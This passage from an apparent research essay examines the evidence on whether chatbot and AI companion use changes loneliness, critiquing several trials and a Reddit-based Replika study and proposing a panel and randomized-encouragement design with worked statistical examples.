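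Participants inevitably knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks. Someone who believes that technology keeps people apart may have made an effort to see friends, or noticed such meetings more and reported feeling more connected. It is somewhat reassuring that emotional state showed no effect, since people who merely wanted to please the researchers, or were happy about the money, would probably have reported a better mood too. But a more specific expectation that giving up AI makes people more sociable could still have influenced the results.

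Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the control group fully complied, according to the software and their own reports. If people who broke the rules gained nothing, the average effect slightly understates the effect of full abstention.

#### Completion rates

In the fourteen-day group, 86% of participants completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 74% of the control group. This is unusual because people more often drop out of the harder task. The abstainers' larger payment probably kept them in the study.

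If the people who left the fourteen-day group were like those who stayed, a rough calculation shows that the effect on loneliness would disappear if the missing quarter of the control group had improved by about 0.4 standard deviations more than the rest. That could happen if control participants who made new friends stopped answering surveys. If the difference between people who left and people who stayed was the same in both groups, it would have to be more than 0.8 standard deviations for the effect to disappear, which is much less likely.

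The researchers used full-information maximum likelihood, and weighted estimates were similar in size and direction. Neither correction would account for a control participant who became less lonely and dropped out before the next survey.

#### The change of model

The preregistered plan was to compare loneliness at the end of the two weeks, controlling for loneliness at the start. In the published main analysis, the researchers instead used a mixed-effects model of all the survey waves and added demographic characteristics. This slightly changes the question, from the difference in loneliness on the last day to the average difference during the abstention period.

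Using more waves is a sensible way to gain precision, and Zhao's group disclosed the change. The estimates were similar when the group used the planned type of model, weighted for dropout, and when it left out the demographic characteristics. But with an original p-value of 0.03, estimates of similar size and direction may not be statistically significant. The researchers preregistered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses, so they didn't correct for testing both. A strict correction for two tests would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

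The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3, three times the one they found. At the precision they achieved, an estimate had to be larger than about 0.09 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.05, a trial like this will usually find no significant effect, and any significant reduction it does find will be an overestimate. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size, at least until another team repeats the trial.

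#### After people went back to AI

Two weeks after the abstention period, the fourteen-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely (p = 0.016). This doesn't mean the effect grew, since the confidence intervals overlap considerably, the researchers used a different model, and only 442 people answered.

A lasting effect could mean that people had revived friendships or started asking others for help again. The fourteen-day group also said it was still using AI less than the control group. Usage data from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference, though the estimates also suggested lower use. If the abstainers had in fact returned to their old habits, it would be harder to attribute the lasting effect to the absence of AI, and more plausible that they had changed how they thought about their social lives or how they reported on them.

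The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had owned a ChatGPT account for longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used AI. Perhaps AI gradually becomes part of people's routines and replaces more of their small exchanges with others. But early adopters differ from later ones in many ways, and the lottery didn't determine when anyone opened an account.

A research grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants. The researchers chose to study ChatGPT before they received the grant, and OpenAI had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

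### Replika users on Reddit

Trials last weeks, and their participants rarely resemble committed users of companion chatbots. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead tried to approximate an experiment using existing data. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and analysed their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

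The study had three control groups: people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people from forums about films and cute animals. A computer program estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness. It had classified about 90% of test posts correctly.

#### How the matching works

The researchers first estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of being a Replika user given what the person had written and how often. The estimate accounted for hundreds of common words, emotional language and earlier signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They then divided people into narrow bands by score and compared Replika users with controls in the same band. If two people had the same score and only one used Replika, the other's outcome could be used to estimate how the user would have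 fared without it.

The matching excluded people who had no good counterparts, which left 1,984 Replika users, or 57% of the original group. The results therefore provide little evidence about users whose posts were very unlike everyone else's, and these may include some of the loneliest or most devoted.

After matching, the groups still differed by as much as 0.23 standard deviations in a recorded characteristic. The researchers considered anything below 0.25 balanced, but 0.23 is more than twice the effect that Zhao's group found on loneliness. If that characteristic was closely related to loneliness, the adjustment was far from perfect.

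The final step was a difference-in-differences analysis, as in the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges. Loneliness in the Replika users' posts increased by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points relative to the three control groups. Signs of depression and suicidal thoughts also increased relative to the controls.

#### Users stayed the same while controls improved

The word "increased" is misleading here. The paper's table of results shows that expressions of loneliness in Replika users' posts barely changed after they joined the forum (+0.03). The difference arises because such expressions fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the control groups.

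This could still be harm if, as the analysis assumes, the users would otherwise have improved as much as the controls. Yuan and colleagues checked this assumption against graphs of the groups' trends in the year before and saw no systematic divergence, but small differences are hard to see in smoothed curves.

People may also turn to Replika when their lives change. Suppose a man's partner leaves him in March and he first posts about Replika in April. His March posts express a lot of loneliness, but the matching uses a yearly average that also includes eleven ordinary months. The method may therefore pair him with someone whose whole year was ordinary. His posts after April would then express more loneliness than his match's, even if Replika had no effect.

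The starting date is each person's first post in a Replika forum. Someone may have talked to Replika for months before that, so the "before" period could already include its effects. Using this date can also affect the measurement, because people's later posts may include many in the forum about companionship and feeling alone. The program would then count more expressions of loneliness simply because people had found a place to discuss it.

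Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't establish causality and that unrecorded life events may have influenced the results. Its strengths are that it covers a whole year and includes people who chose a companion for themselves. But it measures what they wrote in public, and a person may become less lonely and more willing to write about loneliness at the same time.

### Outages, bans and product changes

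A sudden change to a chatbot could provide a better natural experiment, because individual users don't choose its timing. For example, users' loneliness doesn't cause a companion app to fail. Researchers who were already surveying the app's users when it failed could compare the change in those users' loneliness with the change among users of a different app.

Yuan and colleagues write that Replika's abrupt removal of its erotic roleplay feature caused widespread distress among users. Kirk and colleagues mention similar reports after outages and other changes to AI companions, but call this evidence circumstantial. Such reports come from people who complain, and users who didn't care or who called a friend instead have less reason to post.

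Even a well-measured rise in distress after people lose a chatbot wouldn't show that it had been good for them, because a person can miss something that was gradually making them lonelier. A sudden loss may also hurt in ways that a planned break doesn't, particularly if the user feels that a partner's personality has been erased. An outage of a few hours would show only the immediate reaction.

A national ban would last longer and affect everyone in the country, so researchers could compare that country with a neighbour that still allowed the app. But users might switch to another chatbot or get around the ban. Those who did would probably be the most attached, and researchers could learn little from their loneliness about life without a companion chatbot. If the ban followed a public scandal, the news coverage might also change how people felt about the chatbot before it disappeared.

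### Starting, stopping and months of chosen use

Combining the trials may not show whether chatbots make people more or less lonely overall, because taking up a chatbot, giving one up and using one for months can have different effects, even on the same person. An invented example with loneliness on a 0-to-100 scale shows how.

| Time | Never uses a companion | Starts and continues | Starts, then stops after six months |
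|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After two weeks | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| After six months | 50 | 53 | 53 |
| Two weeks later | 50 | 53 | 56 |
| Two months after that | 50 | 53 | 50 |

In this example, the companion is comforting at first but slowly weakens the person's friendships. When the person stops using it, they miss it for a while and then rebuild those friendships. A two-week trial of starting would show that the companion lowers loneliness by 4 points, and a two-week trial of stopping would show that giving it up raises loneliness by 3 points. Both results would be correct for those two weeks, and both would make the companion look helpful, but six months of use makes the person 3 points lonelier than they would have been without it.

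A companion chatbot could just as easily feel awkward for two weeks and then become useful once a shy person has practised enough to talk to classmates. Both possibilities are plausible, so researchers can't extend a short trial's result to a longer period without evidence about what happens in between.

Trials in which people start using a chatbot also differ from trials in which they stop in who takes part. In the four-week trial by Fang's group, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Zhao's participants already used ChatGPT every day, mostly for practical tasks. Stopping reduced their loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, but this doesn't mean that starting had increased it by the same amount, or that a few minutes a day with Replika would. Assigned conversations have had little or no effect, but people may still benefit from giving up a tool they use all day instead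 of asking other people.

Assigning people a companion chatbot can also hide its effects on those who would choose to use one. Suppose one person in five would seek out a companion and become 5 points less lonely, and the other four would be unaffected. If a trial assigned a companion to everyone, the average benefit would be only 1 point, which the trial might well miss. If the companion instead made that one person 5 points lonelier, the same trial could miss serious harm to nearly all of the companion's real customers.

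The amount of use matters too. Participants in the longer trials typically talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes a day because researchers paid them to. Someone who chooses to talk to a companion for two hours every night may give up sleep or evenings with friends to do so. None of the trials followed people for long enough to show how months of assigned use affect loneliness. The panel study by Folk and Dunn lasted a year, but it tracked how much people chose to use chatbots and couldn't assign that use.

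## What a credible claim about AI and loneliness requires

A single study could combine a panel's long follow-up with a trial's random assignment. The design below would test whether taking up a chatbot for company makes people lonelier six months later. The participant numbers and dates are illustrative.

### The question as a trial

Epidemiologists often describe the randomized trial they would run if they could (the target trial), then match each part of it as closely as possible with data on people who made their own choices. This is called target trial emulation. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, provides a 21-item checklist for reporting it.

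| Part of the trial | Target trial | Panel study |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Adults who have never used a chatbot for company | The same, based on a screening survey |
| Use | Start talking to a chatbot for company | People who start by themselves, according to usage logs |
| Comparison | No social chatbot use, but practical use is allowed | People who haven't started by the same date |
| Assignment | By lottery | By choice, with adjustment for earlier loneliness, human contact, health and life events |
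| Start of follow-up | The day of the lottery | The day a person starts, and the same date for the comparison group |
| Main outcome | Loneliness on the three-item UCLA scale after six months | The same |

A study has to follow people from the time they start using a chatbot. Suppose 100 people with a loneliness score of 5 take up a companion chatbot. Within three months, 40 of them become a point lonelier and quit, while the other 60 become half a point less lonely and keep using it. On average, the companion has made people 0.1 points lonelier. But a study that recruits current users in the fourth month finds only the 60 who stayed. They score 4.5, compared with 5 among non-users, so the companion seems to reduce loneliness by half a point. The panel by Zhang and colleagues is open to this bias because everyone in it already used Character.AI.

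When researchers estimate the effect of starting to use a chatbot, they include people who quit early. To estimate the effect of starting and continuing for six months, they must also adjust for whatever made people quit, including changes in loneliness during that time.

Researchers can begin a new comparison every month. Someone who hasn't started using a chatbot by June can serve as a comparison for people who start that month, then count as a starter in September. People still choose whether and when to start, so an unrecorded breakup can still bias the result. Cashin and colleagues advise against the phrase "emulated trial" because readers may think that people were randomly assigned.

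A study of quitting can't replace this target trial, because years of use may leave habits that a short break doesn't undo. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the example of a teenager who still compares herself with others after three weeks off social media. A long-term chatbot user may similarly have lost the habit of asking friends for advice.

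### What the chatbot replaces

The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. In the fifteen-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot lowered loneliness by 11.7 points compared with doing nothing, but by only 3.7 points compared with watching YouTube, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer trials have compared chatbots with other activities, such as texting with a peer or writing a journal in the student trial that UBC describes, and word games in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*.

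Outside a trial, chatbot use replaces time spent on several activities. Suppose a weekly hour with friends lowers someone's usual loneliness by 0.3 points, an hour with a chatbot lowers it by 0.1, and an hour of television has no effect. Replacing an hour with friends then makes the person 0.2 points lonelier, and replacing an hour of television makes them 0.1 points less lonely. If a third of chatbot time replaces friends and the rest replaces television, the average effect is zero.

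The target trial compares chatbot use with whatever people would otherwise have done, so its result depends on what those other activities are. Researchers should therefore record how people spend their evenings before and after they start using a chatbot. They should also report results separately for people with little human contact and people with a lot, measured before their first chatbot conversation because chatbot use may change how much contact they have.

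### Recruiting before first use

The study needs people who haven't used a chatbot for company, and most of them won't start during the study. Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 such adults, and every three months 5% of those who haven't started do. After nine months, about 570 will have started. To follow the last of them for six months, the study must run for fifteen months, with six waves three months apart.

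If a quarter of the participants drop out, about 430 starters and well over 1,000 people who haven't started remain. If loneliness has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a simple comparison of the two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a point.

The panel should begin months before participants sign up for a companion app. Many people probably sign up during a bad week and would soon feel less lonely even if the chatbot did nothing. Researchers can recognise this recovery only if they have loneliness scores from before sign-up. Recruiting people as they sign up would be cheaper, but it would not provide those scores.

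The researchers should also recruit 2,000 people who already use chatbots for company. Studying them can show whether changes in use come before changes in loneliness and what happens when established users stop, though not what happens when someone starts. Finding them takes extensive screening. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to get 625 participants, partly because they needed people willing to give up AI.

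### What to record

At each wave, participants would answer the three-item UCLA scale, then one question about loneliness every evening for a week. The daily answers can capture relief that fades within hours, and averaging them reduces noise. If random error accounts for half of the variation in a single evening's answers, it accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in a seven-day average, provided the errors are independent.

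Studies need to measure human contact separately, preferably in a way that depends little on mood. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan for a large French trial, includes questions about how many lunches and dinners people ate alone in the past seven days and how often they met friends or relatives from outside their household. A lonely person may feel that they never see anyone, but they can probably still remember whether they ate dinner alone on a particular day.

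Participants would agree to share their usage logs, which are more accurate than their memory of how much they used the chatbot. Software on each participant's device could classify conversations as social or practical and send the researchers only the label and duration of each one. More people might agree to this than to sharing their conversations. The researchers should check the labels against full conversations from volunteers, because a conversation can change from practical to social, as when a request for a recipe turns into an hour of talk about a divorce.

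Participants would also report the dates of breakups, moves, illnesses, new jobs and smaller events such as a quarrel with a friend. The researchers would keep a dated record of changes to each chatbot, including new models, memory features, voices and prices. If loneliness rises just after an update among users of that app but not among users of other apps, the update is a plausible cause.

### Keeping people in the study

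Researchers should collect email addresses and phone numbers at the start, so they can still reach participants who leave the recruitment website. They should also pay participants more for later survey waves and keep surveying those who stop using chatbots.

Unequal dropout is especially damaging when the effect is small. Fréget and colleagues planned to use Lee bounds as one check. This method removes people from the group with the higher completion rate until the two groups' rates match, once by taking out the loneliest people and once by taking out the least lonely. The two results show how far dropout could have shifted the estimate, assuming that being in the group with the higher completion rate never made anyone less likely to finish.

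In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, matching the completion rates (86% and 74%) means removing about 13.5% of those who finished in the fourteen-day group. If scores are normally distributed, this can move the group's average by up to 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, while the estimated effect was 0.10. Using people's earlier loneliness would narrow the range of possible effects, but probably not enough to exclude zero.

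### Planning the sample size

The 2,000 existing users can show whether people become lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. This is a question for the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM), and researchers can find out how many people it needs by simulation. Mulder (2022), in *Power Analysis for the Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model*, sets out a method in six steps:

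1. Choose the designs to compare, such as 1,000 people over four waves or 1,500 over five.
2. Decide how large the true effects are in the simulated population.
3. Generate data for one imaginary study.
4. Fit the RI-CLPM to these data.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps many times for each design.
6. Count how often the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. This share is the design's statistical power.

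Mulder's example is about students who feel they don't know themselves and lose motivation to study. Mulder set the true cross-lagged effect at 0.10 standard deviations and had 20% to 30% of any departure from a student's usual level carry over to the next wave. Mulder first simulated 100 studies for each of 171 designs, then 2,000 for each of the 60 most promising. The table shows roughly how many people a study needs for 80% power.

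| Share of variation that is stable | Four waves | Five waves |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 70% | More than 2,000 | 1,600 or more |

With three waves, even 2,000 people weren't enough to detect the effect. A larger stable share also makes the effect harder to detect, because less of the variation is change within people. In the Finnish panel on problematic internet use, 76.5% of the variation in loneliness was stable, so the bottom row may be too optimistic for a study of chatbots. With 2,000 existing users, five waves and 20% dropout, the proposed study would be barely large enough.

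A sample of 1,600 people would be too small to detect an effect of 0.05, and half of published RI-CLPM effects are no larger than that. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so if an effect of 0.10 requires 1,600 people, an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,400. If the waves are equally spaced, researchers can gain some power by assuming that the effect is the same between all neighbouring waves.

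Mulder's example has no missing answers and no measurement error. Mulder's software, *powRICLPM*, lets researchers vary the number of people, the number of waves and the reliability of the measures, and they should use realistic values. With four or more waves, they can also add measurement error to the model itself.

High power doesn't protect against bias, because the simulation assumes that no unmeasured confounder changes over time.

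### Decisions to make before the data arrive

The researchers should first decide how small an effect would still matter. On the UCLA scale, a one-point change means that one of the three answers moves one step, for example from "hardly ever" to "some of the time". An average effect of 0.3 points would result if 30 people in 100 moved one answer by one step and nobody else changed. Suppose they choose 0.3 as the smallest effect that matters. This is a judgement about people's lives, and others may reasonably choose a different number.

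They can then commit to a conclusion for each possible result. If the whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.3, chatbots cause a harm that matters. If it lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3, any effect is too small to matter. If it crosses either limit, it remains unclear whether the effect matters. By this rule, the reduction in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found after two weeks without AI would be statistically significant but too small to matter, since its confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.29 points.

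The preregistered plan should name one main analysis. Here, that analysis compares the six-month UCLA scores of starters and people who haven't started, adjusting for the listed confounders. The RI-CLPM concerns a separate question about existing users, so a significant path in that model couldn't make up for a null result in the main analysis.

Fréget and colleagues also wrote down rival explanations with opposite predictions. Talking to an AI might reduce loneliness by helping people put their worries into words, or increase it by keeping them dwelling on their problems. It might help them cope and see more of their friends, or it might take their friends' place. However, their plan lists five primary measures, including two of loneliness. They planned to correct for multiple tests, but a single primary measure would leave less room for argument about mixed results.

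Other analyses should be able to count against the claim. The plan for this study could include the following checks.

| Check | Result that would count against the claim that chatbots make people lonelier |
|---|---|
| Loneliness before first use | Future starters were already becoming lonelier, while the comparison group was not |
| Logged use instead of reported use | Only reported use predicts loneliness |
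| Dynamic panel model instead of the RI-CLPM for existing users | The path from use to later loneliness disappears or changes sign |
| Model that allows influence within a wave | The path to the next wave disappears, so the data don't support a delayed effect |
| Randomized encouragement to use a chatbot | The estimate clearly contradicts the one from the panel |

Researchers should write down these checks in advance, because it is easy to find a reason to dismiss a model after seeing that its results are inconvenient. If all the checks support the claim, it is more believable but still unproven, since one hidden confounder could affect every analysis that doesn't rely on random assignment.

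### A randomized nudge inside the panel

At month nine, about 3,430 of the original 4,000 non-users still haven't started using chatbots for company. If a quarter drop out, roughly 2,570 of them remain in the study. The researchers could offer a random half of those remaining a free subscription to a companion chatbot, with weekly reminders to use it, and the other half a free podcast subscription with the same number of reminders.

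Suppose that over the next six months, 50% of the people offered the chatbot use one for company, compared with 10% of the others. At the end, the two groups score 5.12 and 5.00 on loneliness. The offer has made people 0.12 points lonelier on average. Because it changed what only 40% of them did, the estimated effect of use is

(5.12 − 5.00) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.3 points.

The random offer is an instrument, and the 0.3 points apply only to compliers, the people who use a chatbot if they get the offer but not otherwise. The offer doesn't change what the other 60% do, so the study can't show how chatbots affect them. EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, explains two assumptions behind the calculation in its guide *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*. The offer must affect loneliness only through chatbot use, and it must not cause anyone to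 avoid chatbots. Weekly reminders about companionship could break the first assumption by making people notice that they are lonely.

Dropping the people who ignored the offer, and comparing only those who accepted it with the control group, can create a false effect. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and both groups average 5.0 on a loneliness scale. Lonelier people are more interested in the offer, so the 40% who accept average 5.6 and the other 60% average 4.6. Dropping the 60% would make the chatbot appear to increase loneliness by 0.6 points. *Don't Drop Noncompliers* shows that this practice can make results statistically significant when they otherwise wouldn't be.

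The study needs many participants. If the offer raises use by 40 percentage points and earlier loneliness explains about half the variation in later loneliness, a study of about 2,500 people has an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point effect on loneliness among compliers. If the offer raises use by only 20 percentage points, the study needs four times as many people.

#### What the French trial adds

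In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) describe an experiment of this kind, run outside a panel and planned for 10,000 adults. They asked a random half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. They report that the assigned group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone.

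This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier. It doesn't necessarily contradict the smaller trials, most of which could easily have missed a small effect. The French trial was planned to be large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, or about 0.09 points on the UCLA scale, so a statistically significant result could still be too small to matter by the 0.3-point standard.

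The comparison also doesn't establish what caused the harm. The assigned group had to think about personal matters every day, and the control group didn't. Daily reflection might have made people lonelier even without an AI, which a third group keeping a private diary could have tested. But reflection by itself doesn't obviously explain why people ate more dinners alone, a change that fits the idea that AI replaced company. Like other assigned trials, this one included many people who would never have chosen to confide in a chatbot.

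#### A pause for existing users

At month twelve, after the first five waves, the researchers could pay a random half of the existing users to stop companion conversations for four weeks. Their software would block only these conversations and leave practical use alone, unlike the software Zhao and colleagues used. The researchers can also use random assignment to the pause as an instrumental variable, with logs to measure how much social use fell. Participants should be free to end the pause at any time, since some may rely on a chatbot when they are in distress.

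The panel would already have a year of data on these people, so researchers could test whether those who tended to be lonelier after heavier use also benefit most from stopping. If so, the panel's within-person patterns would be stronger evidence of real effects.

### What each design can support

Born in Bradford, a research programme that follows families in an English city, argues that social media research should focus more on interventions, and that the average effect on the population isn't really what policymakers need. The same applies to chatbots. A government considering a daily time limit on their use needs to know what the limit would do, since people might respond by phoning a friend or switching to another app.

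A rule for a whole school or country also changes what people's friends do. For changes on this scale, including widespread access to generative AI, Felton recommends cluster-randomized trials, which randomly assign entire groups, such as schools.

The table gives the strongest claim each design supports when done well. It uses loneliness as the example, but the direction could be reversed in every row. The trial by Fang and colleagues belongs in two rows because the researchers assigned the chatbot's voice but participants chose how long to talk.

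| Design | Strongest sentence it supports | Sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One-time survey | "People who use chatbots for company are lonelier than people who don't." | "Chatbots make people lonely." |
| Panel with a CLPM | "Among people who were equally lonely in January, heavier users were lonelier in March." | "Using a chatbot in January made people lonelier in March." |
| Panel with an RI-CLPM and at least four waves | "After using chatbots more than usual, people tended to be lonelier than usual." | "Years of chatbot use make people lonely." |
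| Daily surveys with usage logs | "People were less lonely than usual in the hours after a conversation." | "Chatbots cure loneliness." |
| Target trial emulation | "If we have measured the important confounders, starting to use a chatbot for company raised loneliness by this much after six months." | "A trial shows that chatbots cause loneliness." |
| Trial that assigns a chatbot or one of its features | "Over four weeks, this chatbot made these participants lonelier than the alternative we gave them." | "People who choose this chatbot will become lonelier." |
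| Amount of use that participants choose within a trial | "Participants who chose to talk longer were lonelier at the end." | "A randomized trial shows that heavy use causes loneliness." |
| Randomized encouragement, analysed as an instrument | "Among people who used a chatbot because of our offer, use raised loneliness by this much." | "Use raises everyone's loneliness by this much." |
| Randomized pause | "Existing users who were willing to stop became less lonely during a pause of this length." | "Starting to use a chatbot made them lonely." |
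| Cluster-randomized trial of a policy | "This rule reduced average loneliness in these schools, counting pupils who never used a chatbot." | "Any restriction on chatbots will reduce loneliness." |
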